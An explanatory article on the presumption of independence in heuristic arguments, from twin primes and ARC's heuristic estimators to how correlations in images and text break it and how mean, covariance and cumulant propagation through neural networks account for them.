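# The presumption of independence in heuristic arguments about neural networks, and why it fails on images and text

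## What the presumption of independence is

A heuristic argument is reasoning that gives a best guess about a quantity and that anyone can overturn by pointing out structure it left out. Mathematicians have long used such arguments on questions they cannot settle by proof. Most of these arguments rely on the presumption of independence, which means estimating the average of two quantities' product as the product of their averages when nothing is known about how the quantities are related. In 2022 three researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety, posed the problem of turning this kind of reasoning into a formal method. They hoped eventually to use it on neural networks, the programs behind current AI, whose behaviour depends on a very large number of learned values called weights.

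### Expectation, covariance and independence

A random variable is a quantity whose value depends on chance, such as the number a die shows. Its expectation, written E[X], is the average of its possible values, each weighted by its probability. For a fair die, the expectation is 3.5. Two variables are independent if learning the value of one doesn't change the probabilities for the other, as with two separate dice. For independent variables, E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y], so the product of two fair dice rolls averages 3.5 × 3.5 = 12.25.

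The covariance of X and Y is E[XY] − E[X]E[Y], the amount by which this equation fails. It is positive when the two tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. If Y copies the first die, the product averages about 15.17, and the covariance is about 2.92. Correlation is covariance scaled to lie between −1 and 1.

Independence implies zero covariance, but the converse is false. Let X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let Y = X². Then E[X] = 0 and E[XY] = E[X³] = 0, so the covariance is zero even though X completely determines Y. Covariance measures only linear association, and there is none here because Y rises equally on both sides of X = 0.

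For two yes-or-no events, zero covariance does mean independence. If each variable is 1 when its event happens and 0 when it does not, E[XY] is the probability that both happen, and zero covariance means this equals the product of their separate probabilities. With three events, zero covariance between every pair is not enough. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, and the events are that the first lands heads, that the second lands heads, and that the two match. Any two of these events are independent, but together they determine the third. Cumulants, which extend covariance to groups of three or more variables, can detect this kind of dependence.

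### Twin primes

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) state the rule for events in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. Someone who has estimates of P(A) and P(B), but does not know how A and B are related, should estimate the probability of both as P(A) × P(B) and revise that estimate if a relation is found. They do not claim that the rule is new. The mathematician Terence Tao had described essentially the same rule in a 2012 blog post, where he called it the "basic heuristic". He paired it with an "advanced heuristic" for events that have a known connection, which treats them as independent once that connection has been taken into account. The case for the basic rule is a modest one, that someone who must give an estimate, and has no reason to expect either a positive or a negative correlation, has little choice but to guess that the correlation is zero.

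Their main example, also Tao's, is the twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. By the prime number theorem, a random whole number x up to a large number N is prime with probability roughly 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm, and so is x + 2. Calculating the probability that both are prime is extraordinarily difficult, so the heuristic argument treats the two events as independent and multiplies their probabilities. This gives 1/ln²N, or about N/ln²N pairs up to N, a count that grows without limit as N does. If the different pairs are also treated as independent of one another, the argument gives probability 1 to the twin prime conjecture, which states that there are infinitely many twin primes.

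The naive estimate N/ln²N presumes independence everywhere, and it is too low because it ignores the effect of small divisors. A prime x above 2 is odd, so x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. The other primes lower the estimate. Two unrelated numbers are both not divisible by 3 with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, but x and x + 2 are both not divisible by 3 only when x leaves remainder 2, which happens a third of the time. The estimate must therefore be multiplied by 3/4. The factor is 15/16 for 5 and 35/36 for 7, and it soon gets very close to 1. The product of the factors for all odd primes is the twin prime constant, C₂ ≈ 0.660. With the doubling for oddness, the corrected estimate is 2C₂N/ln²N, about 30% above the naive one. Each of these steps names a correlation, which means stating a dependence in the argument so that the estimate accounts for it. The Hardy–Littlewood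 conjecture implies that no further correction matters for large N, and actual counts agree with it.

Progress toward a proof has been far slower. In 2013 Yitang Zhang showed that some gap of at most 70,000,000 occurs infinitely often between consecutive primes. James Maynard and then the collaborative Polymath project lowered this bound to 246, where it stayed for many years (Lewulis, 2026, *Clusters of primes revisited*). Stadlmann (2026) proved 240 in *Bounded gaps between primes*. Weijie Su of OpenAI reached 186 with an internal version of the company's GPT-6 Astra model, but considers the conjecture itself still far off, according to an interview by the Chinese journalist 韩 (2026, *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*). The conjecture requires a gap of 2, and the sieve methods behind all these results are limited by the "parity barrier". According to Lewulis, getting past it would take arithmetic information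 well beyond reach. The heuristic estimate takes only a few lines because it reflects only the correlations somebody has noticed, while a proof has to exclude all the others.

### Chance and overlooked structure

A heuristic estimate can be wrong in two ways. One is chance. Under the naive argument, each x between 10,000 and 10,100 has about a one in a hundred chance of starting a twin prime pair, so the predicted number of pairs is about one. There are four, starting at 10,007, 10,037, 10,067 and 10,091. If pairs occur independently with an average of one, there will be four or more about 2% of the time. If the 30% correction raises the average to 1.3, this happens about 4% of the time. Four pairs is therefore a little unusual, but no reason to doubt the method.

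The other is overlooked structure. Suppose the question had been about pairs x and x + 1. The same reasoning gives N/ln²N pairs and probability 1 that there are infinitely many. But one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. Christiano and colleagues conclude that these probabilities measure only the uncertainty from chance and don't allow for someone noticing a reason to redo the calculation.

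Some structure is harder to notice than evenness. One example is the equation x³ + y³ = z³ in positive whole numbers. Up to a large number M there are about M^(1/3) cubes, hence about M^(2/3) pairs of them, and a number of size M is itself a cube with probability around M^(−2/3). The two powers cancel, so the naive estimate is a roughly constant number of solutions each time M doubles, and infinitely many overall. In fact there are none, because the algebra of the equation rules them out, but showing this takes substantial number theory.

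It is difficult to measure how often the presumption succeeds. Christiano and colleagues sampled Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory and judged that more than 75% of the sampled problems had a heuristic argument of this kind that they found convincing. They warn against taking the figure too seriously because, without a formal standard, the person judging could find a convincing argument for whatever they already believe. The figure also measures how often such arguments exist, not how often they are right. Mathematicians still rely on probabilistic judgments. Gowers (2023) holds that these judgments are essential to the search for proofs, where researchers have to decide which approaches are worth pursuing.

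### Heuristic estimators

The formal standard for proofs is a verifier, a program that takes a statement and a candidate proof and either accepts the proof or gives no verdict on the statement. Christiano and colleagues propose a counterpart for heuristic arguments, called a heuristic estimator. It is an efficient program that takes a precisely defined quantity and a set of arguments and returns a best guess at the quantity's value, even when the set is empty. It takes a set because no single heuristic argument settles a question. If Alice gives a reason to raise the estimate and Bob gives a reason to lower it, the program has to combine them.

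Such programs are easy to write badly. For example, a program could accept only proofs of upper and lower bounds and return their midpoint. Suppose A and B are each 0 or 1, but their definitions are so complicated that nobody can prove anything more about them. The program then estimates AB as 1/2, though it should estimate 1/4, as for two coin flips that seem unrelated. It also estimates A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) as 1/2 each, so the four estimates add up to 2, even though the quantities themselves always add up to 1.

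To rule out this kind of incoherence, the paper lists six properties that a good estimator should have.

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Constant expectations | The estimate of a fixed number is that number. |
| Linearity | The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y. |
| Respect for proofs | For any proof that X is at least 0, there is a matching argument that keeps the estimate at or above 0, whatever other arguments accompany it. |
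| Independence of irrelevant arguments | An argument with no bearing on X leaves the estimate of X alone. |
| Invariance to repetition and rearrangement | Repeating or reordering the arguments changes nothing. |
| Presumption of independence | If no argument gives a reason to connect X and Y, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates. |

Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. They could state the two about irrelevant arguments and independence only informally, because "irrelevant" and "a reason to connect" are part of what needs defining. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposed a further property, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors easily. For example, if a simple check shows that its estimates are usually too low, they should have been higher.

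The list does not include the natural requirement that every valid argument bring the estimate closer to the truth, which no estimator could meet. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1 and nothing else is known about them, so the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 moves the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so a valid argument has increased the error from 1 to 2. Someone who picks arguments to mislead can usually make the estimate worse in this way.

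A small logic circuit shows the difficulty in a form closer to neural networks. The circuit takes three random bits and ends in an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. Those inputs come from two AND gates. Presuming independence at every gate, Christiano and colleagues get a probability of 3/8 that each AND gate outputs 1, and so a probability of 3/8 × 5/8 + 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64 that the circuit outputs 1. But the AND gates share an input and usually give the same output, so the true probability is 2/8, a little over half the estimate. An obvious repair is to specify in the argument which correlations to track through the circuit. The paper includes an estimator built that way, but it often returns "probabilities" below 0 or above 1.

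Allowing arguments to use any structure creates another problem. Number theorists often model the primes as a random set in which each number x appears with probability 1/ln x. Suppose an argument may prove any property of the primes, and the estimator then treats them as a random set with that property. Christiano and colleagues point out that one can then reach any conclusion by choosing a suitable property. An estimator therefore needs a way to distinguish real corrections from contrived ones, but nobody has an adequate definition of "contrived".

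### Why researchers want such arguments for neural networks

A neural network is like a very large circuit that uses numbers instead of bits, and many questions about its safety concern an average over its inputs, such as how often it does something harmful. Jenner (2022), in *ARC paper*, places heuristic arguments between two established ways of studying networks, interpretability research and formal verification. Interpretability research looks for explanations that people can understand, while a heuristic argument only has to be checkable by a machine. Formal verification requires certainty; heuristic arguments do not, and the hope is that this makes them much easier to find. Jenner's list of uses includes estimating the probability of rare failures, or of failures on kinds of input that are hard to sample.

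The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* gives reasons not to insist on proof, starting from an experiment by Jason Gross and colleagues. They trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, on a simple algorithmic task and then proved several lower bounds on its accuracy. Checking every possible input gives the exact accuracy but makes the proof enormously long, while a one-line proof shows only that the accuracy is at least 0%. Between these extremes, shorter proofs gave looser bounds, because a proof has to account for every way in which parts of the network might interact, including interactions irrelevant to the behaviour in question. Each interaction leaves an error term, and the proof must allow for its worst case. Ten thousand errors of size 1 could add up to 10,000, but if they are independent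 and as often negative as positive, their sum is typically around 100. ARC produced a heuristic explanation of the same transformer that approximated the error terms instead of bounding them, and its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy.

The underlying obstacle is that a lack of structure is hard to prove. For example, SHA-256, a standard function for scrambling data, turns a string of 256 bits into another such string, and we can ask whether any input produces all zeros. If we treat the inputs to each of its operations as independent, every output bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a given input yields all zeros with probability 2^(−256). There are 2^256 possible inputs, so the chance that at least one yields all zeros is about 63%. No one is close to proving whether such an input exists, but an argument that substantially changed this estimate would be a major event in cryptography.

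Interpretability researchers already reason like this. In an example from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a neuron in an image network detects curves, partly using input from a simpler curve detector in an earlier layer. A proof about the later neuron would have to rule out any "anti-curve detector" elsewhere that cancels the signal. In practice, researchers presume there is none until someone finds one. ARC hopes that a sufficiently thorough search for structure can make such conclusions robust without a worst-case guarantee. The conclusions then depend on the search, and the pairs x and x + 1 show how convincing an argument can look when the search has missed something.

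For the logic circuit and SHA-256, the search only had to cover the computation itself, because the inputs were random bits with no structure. When a network labels photographs or continues sentences, its inputs depend on one another before the first layer computes anything, and in far more ways than a single observation like the one about even numbers could cover. What happens to an argument that presumes independence by default when the inputs have this much structure?

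## How images and text violate independence

A network's average behaviour depends on its input distribution, which is how likely each possible input is. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually show the same object, and the words on a page mostly concern the same subject, so an argument that presumes independence describes the input wrongly. The resulting error depends on the network's weights. The same correlations can make an estimate that presumes independence hundreds of times too low for one part of a network and a hundred times too high for another.

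### Three sources of dependence

A unit, or neuron, computes a weighted sum of its inputs and then usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. The outputs of two units can depend on each other because their inputs are correlated, because they share inputs, or because training has shaped their weights.

Two units can have correlated inputs even when they share no pixels. If one takes its input from the left half of a photograph and the other from the right half, a photograph of a snowy field gives both of them bright pixels. This correlation comes from the data, so studying the weights alone can't reveal it.

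Shared inputs make units dependent even when the inputs are independent of one another. Suppose two units each add up 100 independent pixels of equal variance, and 50 of these pixels are the same for both. Their outputs have a correlation of 0.5, or −0.5 if one unit subtracts the common pixels instead. This correlation is a property of the network, since we can calculate it from the weights for a given input distribution. The two AND gates in the logic circuit of Christiano and colleagues were also dependent because of shared inputs.

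The Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on their neighbours, has the same problem on a larger scale. Each cell's next state depends on the three-by-three block around it, and the blocks around two cells that share a side overlap in six cells. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life*, adjacent cells are very highly correlated after a single step. An estimate that ignores this correlation predicts that living cells die out much faster than they do and that fewer remain in the end.

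In a wide network with random weights, the effect is much weaker. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies such networks with independent Gaussian inputs, so units depend on each other only because they share inputs. The covariance between two units is typically of order 1/√n, where n is the number of units in a layer. For n = 256, the largest width in the paper's experiments, 1/√n is about 0.06.

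Training adds further dependence because it adjusts the weights to the data. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to compress lists of words. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in a stretch of Wikipedia text, and the network had to reconstruct the list from at most a thousand numbers. Because there are fewer numbers than words, the representations of different words overlap, and the reconstruction of "Christmas" picks up contributions from other words. These contributions would be noise if words occurred independently, but many of them improve the trained network's reconstruction. For example, "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, and the presence of one raises the reconstructed value of the other. The representations of the months form a ring that reflects the correlations between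 them. The pattern is strongest when the compression is severe or when training penalises large weights.

An estimate that presumes words are independent would treat this help as noise and overstate the network's error. The weights are a property of the network, but explaining why training produced them requires the data.

### Photographs

Correlation between pixels is highest for neighbours and falls slowly with distance. *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?* (Chowers and Weiss, 2022) measured it in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard collections of labelled photographs. It was still above 0.5 at a distance of 10 pixels, even though a CIFAR-10 image is only 32 pixels wide. The correlation depends little on where the pair is in the image, which *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (2026) treats as perhaps the simplest property to expect of any large and varied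 set of images.

Chowers and Weiss also measured the correlation after the first layer of an image-recognition network. With random weights, outputs at different positions were almost exactly as correlated as the pixels themselves, and this hardly varied over 100 random choices of weights. With trained weights, the correlation between outputs 10 pixels apart fell to about 0.2. The correlation therefore comes from the data, but the weights determine how much of it remains after the first layer. Training on random labels changed the first layer in the same way, so the change reflects the statistics of the images and has little to do with recognising objects.

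The power spectrum also describes these correlations. An image can be written as a sum of waves, which are patterns of light and dark stripes ranging from broad to fine, and the power spectrum gives the average squared strength of the waves at each frequency. If pixels were independent, it would be flat. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (Batterman and Woodward, 2025) reviews measurements that the physicists Ruderman and Bialek made in the 1990s from photographs of trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey park. The power fell with frequency k as 1/k^(2−η), with η = 0.19, so doubling the frequency divides the power by about 3.5. This power law has no characteristic scale, so zooming in or out leaves the statistics the same. When Ruderman turned every pixel pure black or pure white, η changed only to 0.20, and photographs from quite different environments show similar scaling.

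A Gaussian distribution can have any power spectrum, so the exponent does not by itself show non-Gaussian structure, though Batterman and Woodward link the two. Averaging blocks of pixels gives better evidence. If pixels were independent, the central limit theorem would make the distribution of these averages approach a Gaussian as the blocks grew. In Ruderman and Bialek's photographs, the distribution kept its shape for blocks of up to 32 × 32 pixels, with tails much heavier than a Gaussian's. *On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) found nearly exponential tails in another collection.

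The outputs of edge filters also have heavy tails. A simple edge filter subtracts the brightness on one side of a small patch from the brightness on the other. Most patches are smooth, so the output is usually close to zero, but at the border of an object it can be very large. *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals* reports non-Gaussian outputs for a Gabor filter, a common mathematical model of an edge detector. *Statistics of Deep Generated Images* (2017) reports that on natural images, almost any filter whose weights sum to zero gives a sharp peak, heavy tails and a kurtosis above 3, the value for a Gaussian. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean, measured in standard deviations.

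Heavy tails matter most for rare events. The Laplace distribution, for example, has exponential tails and a kurtosis of 6. It yields values more than four standard deviations from the mean about 0.35% of the time, 55 times as often as a Gaussian.

### Text

Letters and words are not numbers, so researchers usually measure their dependence by mutual information. This is the number of bits saved by encoding two symbols with their true joint probabilities instead of presuming independence, and it is zero only when the symbols are independent. Lin and Tegmark (2016), in *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics*, found that the mutual information between two characters in English or French text falls roughly as a power of the distance between them. They also proved that a Markov process, in which each symbol depends directly only on the one before, cannot produce such a decay,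 and its mutual information typically falls exponentially. In real text, a bracket may close a hundred characters after it opens, and a process with so short a memory cannot reliably reproduce this.

Exponential and power-law decay differ greatly over long distances. In Wikipedia text, *Mutual Information Scaling and Expressive Power of Sequence Models* (2019) found exponential decay within about 10 characters, roughly the length of a word. Between about 50 and 1,000 characters, the mutual information fell only as distance to the power −0.3, so about 40% of the mutual information at 50 characters remains at 1,000. At the exponential rate that Lin and Tegmark plotted for comparison, less than one part in 10^68 would remain. The exact curve is uncertain, since it differed considerably between two portions of the same collection.

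Dependence between whole words is harder to measure. A vocabulary of 10,000 words has 100 million ordered pairs, most of which never occur in a sample of ordinary size, so sampling error hides the weak dependence between distant words. *Do Neural Nets Learn Statistical Laws behind Natural Language?* (2017) reports that the curve for words levelled off after two or three points. It accepts that text has long-range correlations but questions whether this method demonstrates a power law.

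Later studies reduced the problem in different ways. *Rethinking the Relationship between the Power Law and Hierarchical Structures* (2025) replaced words with their parts of speech, which leaves far fewer pairs, and found that a power law fitted better than an exponential. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, worked with tokens, the words and pieces of words that language models process. For every pair of tokens, they took the probability of finding one at a given position and the other n places later, and subtracted the product of their separate probabilities. The presumption of independence sets this difference, the covariance, to zero. The strongest pattern in the resulting table of covariances decayed as n^(−0.88) in a collection of machine-written children's stories and, up to about 32 tokens, as n^(−0.94)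 in Wikipedia text, so doubling the distance roughly halved it. Beyond about 32 tokens, the Wikipedia covariances decayed at a different rate.

Whole passages share more information than such pairs suggest. Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, estimated how much information a passage shares with the passage of equal length just before it. In books and scientific documents, the shared information grew as the passage length raised to a power between 0.56 and 0.66, over three orders of magnitude, so doubling the length of both passages raises it by about half. Extra context improved predictions at every length they tried, with no sign of levelling off. The estimates use language models' predictions and are only a proxy for the true mutual information, but four models from two families gave nearly identical curves. Program code and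 formal proofs did not follow the same simple power law.

### Pairs, larger groups and hidden causes

An explanation could list the correlation of every pair of pixels and still leave out most of what makes a photograph recognisable. An image is a sum of waves, each with a strength and a phase. The phase fixes where the wave's light and dark stripes fall, and the power spectrum records only the strengths. Scrambling an image by giving its waves random phases therefore preserves the power spectrum, and hence the average correlation between pixels at each separation, but the result looks like cloud or smoke. An edge appears only where waves of many frequencies line up, and random phases destroy that alignment.

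*A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* compares CIFAR-10 photographs with fractal noise, a random texture. They look very different, yet the squared strengths of their waves have very similar covariances. Each wave taken alone also has a roughly Gaussian distribution across the photographs, so the structure that distinguishes a photograph lies in how the waves combine.

In a scrambled image, an edge filter adds up many waves with unrelated phases, so its output is close to Gaussian. The output has the same variance as on the original image but lacks the heavy tails. An estimate that used all the covariances but nothing else would predict the spread of the output correctly but be badly wrong about very large outputs. Cumulants above the second order, which are zero for a Gaussian, capture some of this missing structure. Batterman and Woodward argue that image recognition depends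 on this structure, because correlations between pairs of pixels can suggest whether two pixels belong to the same object but are not enough to distinguish a dog from a cat.

Text also loses information when its parts stay the same and only their arrangement changes. Lufkin and colleagues cut the earlier of two passages into chunks of 24 tokens and shuffled all of them except the one next to the later passage. This reduced the information the two passages shared. Shuffling chunks of 240 or 2,400 tokens reduced it less. This is only a loose counterpart to scrambling phases, since shuffling also changes the distances between pairs of words.

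Listing the dependences group by group quickly becomes impractical. 100 pixels contain 4,950 pairs, 161,700 groups of three and almost four million groups of four. But a single hidden cause may produce many of these dependences. If one object covers all 100 pixels, its colour and the light falling on it affect every pixel, so the pixels all depend on one another.

Ruderman built a model of images on this idea. Cardboard shapes, each painted a random shade of grey, fall at random places on a plane, and the image is the pile seen from above. Two pixels have the same shade if they lie on the same visible shape, and independent shades otherwise, so their correlation is the probability that they lie on the same visible shape. This happens exactly when the topmost shape covering at least one of the pixels covers both. The probability is therefore p₂/(p₁ + p₂), where p₂ is the chance that a random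 shape covers both pixels and p₁ the chance that it covers exactly one.

This model reproduces the power law of real photographs if its shapes have a suitable mix of sizes. *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) repeats the usual explanation, that natural images are collages of independent objects whose sizes follow a power law. According to *Dead leaves and the dirty ground* (2012), if the frequency of shapes of size s falls as s^(−(3+η)), the correlation at distance x falls as x^(−η) and the power spectrum as 1/k^(2−η). With η = 0.19, doubling the distance lowers the correlation by only 12%. Other researchers had attributed the power law to occlusion, in which objects hide parts of one another, but the 2012 paper concludes that occlusion is neither necessary nor sufficient.

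The topic of a text has a similar role to an object in an image. A passage about winter holidays makes "December", "Christmas" and "snow" all more likely, and someone who knows the topic learns less about one of these words from seeing another. The 10,000 words in the experiment by Prieto and colleagues form about 50 million pairs, but a small number of underlying patterns account for much of their covariance. Generative models of the inputs represent such hidden causes explicitly. This is the same reasoning as in Tao's "advanced heuristic", which presumes independence only after accounting for a known connection.

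### An example with 100 pixels

Suppose a unit takes input from 100 pixels, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and every pair of pixels has correlation 0.5. This happens, for instance, if each pixel is the sum of a shade shared by all 100 and an independent part of its own, both with variance 0.5.

If the unit adds up the pixels, the variance of the sum is the sum of the 100 pixel variances plus the covariances of all 9,900 ordered pairs. Under independence the covariances are zero, so the variance is 100 and the standard deviation is 10. The actual covariances add 4,950, which raises the variance to 5,050 and the standard deviation to about 71. If we treat the sum as Gaussian and assume independence, 30 is three standard deviations above the mean, and the chance that the sum exceeds it is about 0.00135. With the actual covariances, 30 is only 0.42 standard deviations above the mean, and the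 chance is about 0.34. The estimate that assumes independence is therefore about 250 times too low.

If the unit instead adds 50 of the pixels and subtracts the other 50, the naive estimate stays the same, because changing the sign of an independent pixel does not change its variance. But the common shade cancels, leaving only the pixels' own parts, with a total variance of 100 × 0.5 = 50. The true standard deviation is about 7, and the chance of exceeding 30 is about 0.00001. This time the naive estimate is more than 100 times too high.

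For any weights, the true variance is half the sum of the squared weights plus half the square of their sum. The naive variance is the sum of the squared weights. The two are equal when the unit adds 55 pixels and subtracts 45, because the weights then sum to 10, and both the square of that sum and the sum of the squared weights are 100.

| What the unit does | Naive standard deviation | True standard deviation | Naive chance of exceeding 30 | True chance |
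|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds all 100 | 10 | 71 | 0.001 | 0.34 |
| Adds 55, subtracts 45 | 10 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Adds 50, subtracts 50 | 10 | 7 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |

A fixed safety margin cannot correct the naive estimate, because the direction of the error depends on the weights. If each weight's sign were chosen independently and with equal odds, the naive variance would be right on average over many such units, though often wrong for a particular one. But trained weights do not have random signs. Chowers and Weiss found that trained first layers respond only weakly to the lowest frequencies, which include the overall brightness of a patch. Units in real image networks therefore often resemble the unit that subtracts half of its pixels, for which the naive estimate is too high.

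### When the naive estimate survives

Whitening is a linear transformation that removes the correlation between every pair of inputs and gives each input a variance of 1. This makes the naive variance correct for every unit, whatever its weights. Chowers and Weiss proved that, under simplifying assumptions, the first layer of a purely linear network approaches whitening as training continues. Real networks whiten their inputs only partially, which is why some correlation was left at 10 pixels. Whitening removes all dependence from Gaussian inputs but not from photographs, because the usual methods change the strengths of the waves and keep their phases. The edges therefore remain, and estimates of rare, large outputs are still wrong.

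Weights that cancel the common part of the inputs also keep the naive estimate accurate, provided that part is small. With a correlation of 0.01 in place of 0.5, the unit that subtracts half its pixels has a true variance of 99, and the naive chance of exceeding 30 is only about 5% too high. The unit that adds all 100 pixels has a variance of 199, and its true chance of exceeding 30 is about 0.017, still 12 times the naive figure. Its variance nearly doubles because it includes 9,900 correlation terms, even though a correlation of 0.01 would be hard to notice in any single pair.

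Treating many weakly dependent parts as independent is therefore safe only if the dependences tend to cancel. Suppose 256 units have equal variance and correlations of about 1/16 in magnitude, the typical size in the random networks of Wu and colleagues. If all the correlations were positive, the variance of the units' sum would be about 17 times what it would be under independence. If their signs were random, they would mostly cancel, and the variance would typically differ from its value under independence by only about a tenth.

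A random network's outputs for different inputs can also be close to independent. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) derives a condition under which a very wide random network behaves like a random function in this way. The activation function, which each unit applies to its weighted sum, must be nonlinear and must average to zero over Gaussian inputs. The S-shaped function tanh meets this condition. The widely used ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, does not, because its average is positive and adds a similar contribution for every input. Even when the condition holds, the remaining dependence shrinks only as a power of the width.

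Both results require random weights, but training fits the weights to correlations in the data, such as the one between "December" and "Christmas", so there is no general reason to expect the errors to cancel. Each later layer then takes these correlated outputs as inputs. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* raises this problem for studying a network one neuron at a time, because each neuron's behaviour is correlated with that of the others, even though each neuron is simple given the layer before it.

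## Carrying named correlations through a network

An estimate can account for correlations between units by describing a whole layer at a time. It starts with statistics of the inputs, such as their means and covariances, and uses the weights to calculate the same statistics for each layer in turn, up to the output, without running the network on any input. Methods differ in which statistics they keep. Mean propagation treats the units of a layer as independent, covariance propagation keeps the covariance of every pair, and cumulant propagation adds statistics of larger groups of units.

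Researchers have mostly tried these methods on multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. Each layer multiplies its input vector x by a matrix of weights W to get its units' weighted sums, z = Wx, and then applies the activation function φ to each sum. The first step is linear and easy to handle, and nearly all the approximation happens in the second.

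### Mean propagation

Wu and colleagues use a version of mean propagation that keeps the mean of every unit and a single variance, averaged over the layer. The linear step multiplies the vector of means by W. If the units are presumed independent, the variance of each weighted sum is the layer's average variance times the sum of the squared weights. The method then treats each sum as Gaussian, calculates the mean and variance after applying φ, and averages the new variances for use in the next layer.

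Suppose a network has two Gaussian inputs, x₁ and x₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Its two units compute z₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and z₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2, and its output is y = ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂). The ReLU of a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ has mean σ/√(2π), or about 0.399σ. Mean propagation gives z₁ and z₂ each a variance of 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so it estimates a mean of about 0.399 for each ReLU and 0 for y.

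### Covariance propagation

Covariance propagation replaces the single variance with the full covariance matrix Σ. The entry in row i and column j is the covariance of units i and j, so the diagonal entries are the variances. If x has covariance matrix Σ, then Wx has covariance matrix WΣWᵀ, where Wᵀ is the transpose of W. This formula is exact whether or not x is Gaussian.

In the example, Σ has 1s on the diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere. The variance of z₁ is (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8)/2 = 1.8, the variance of z₂ is (1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8)/2 = 0.2, and their covariance is 0. The standard deviations are therefore 1.34 and 0.45, and the ReLU outputs average 0.535 and 0.178. The mean of y is the difference, about 0.36. Naming one correlation is enough to correct the estimate to the true value, because weighted sums of jointly Gaussian inputs are themselves Gaussian.

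At the activation function, covariance propagation treats the whole layer as jointly Gaussian, which means that every weighted sum of its units is Gaussian. The mean and variance of each φ(zᵢ) then require only a one-dimensional integral, which has a closed form for ReLU. For the covariance of two different units there is a series, which Wu and colleagues credit to Wright and colleagues (2024):

Cov[φ(zᵢ), φ(zⱼ)] = Σₖ (1/k!) × aₖ(i) × aₖ(j) × Cov[zᵢ, zⱼ]^k, summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

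The Hermite coefficient aₖ(i) is the average of the kth derivative of φ at zᵢ when zᵢ is Gaussian with its own mean and variance. For ReLU, a₁(i) is the probability that zᵢ is positive, and a₂(i) is the probability density of zᵢ at zero.

The series is useful because its first term is nearly exact when the covariance is small. For two standard Gaussian sums with a covariance of 1/16, both with a₁ = 1/2, the first term is 1/4 × 1/16 = 0.0156. The second term is only 0.0003, so dropping everything after the first gives an error of about 2%. With a covariance of 0.8, the first term is 0.20 and the true value is 0.254, an error of about a fifth. For a variance, which is the covariance of a unit with itself, the first term gives 0.25 when the true value is 0.341.

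Wu and colleagues therefore use only the first term for pairs of different units and calculate the variances exactly. Their covariance propagation multiplies each off-diagonal entry by a₁(i) × a₁(j). This takes little compute and is accurate as long as different units are only weakly correlated.

### Cumulant propagation

The outputs of a ReLU are not Gaussian, since about half of them are exactly zero. This caused no error in the example because the output came straight after the first ReLU. Suppose one more unit computes ReLU(y). Covariance propagation has the right mean and variance for y, 0.36 and 0.68, but it treats y as Gaussian and so estimates the average of ReLU(y) at 0.54, when the true average is 0.46.

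Cumulants describe what the Gaussian leaves out. The cumulant κ(X) of a single variable is its mean, and κ(X, Y) is a covariance. Higher cumulants follow from the partition formula. A partition divides a set of variables into groups so that each variable is in exactly one group. The average of a product is the sum, over all partitions, of the product of the groups' cumulants:

E[X₁X₂…Xₖ] = Σ over partitions π of {1, …, k} of Π over groups S in π of κ(Xᵢ : i in S)

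Three variables have five partitions, so

E[XYZ] = κ(X)κ(Y)κ(Z) + κ(X, Y)κ(Z) + κ(X, Z)κ(Y) + κ(Y, Z)κ(X) + κ(X, Y, Z).

The last term, the third cumulant, is the part of the average that the means and covariances don't account for. In the example of the two fair coins, the three events are that the first lands heads, that the second lands heads, and that they match. Each event has probability 1/2 and every pair has zero covariance, so the first four terms add up to 1/8. But all three events happen exactly when both coins land heads, which has probability 1/4. The third cumulant is therefore 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8.

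Cumulants pass through the linear step in the same way as covariances, with one copy of W for each variable in the group. At the activation function, each new cumulant is an infinite sum of products of Hermite coefficients and old cumulants, which an algorithm has to truncate. For the mean of a single unit, the first correction to the Gaussian answer is a₃ × κ₃/6, where κ₃ is the third cumulant of the unit's weighted sum. In the example, κ₃ is 0.76 and a₃ is −0.23, so the correction is −0.03. The fourth cumulant contributes another −0.02.

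| Method | Estimated average of ReLU(y) |
|---|---|
| Mean propagation | 0.33 |
| Covariance propagation | 0.54 |
| With the third cumulant of y | 0.51 |
| With the fourth cumulant as well | 0.49 |
| True value | 0.46 |

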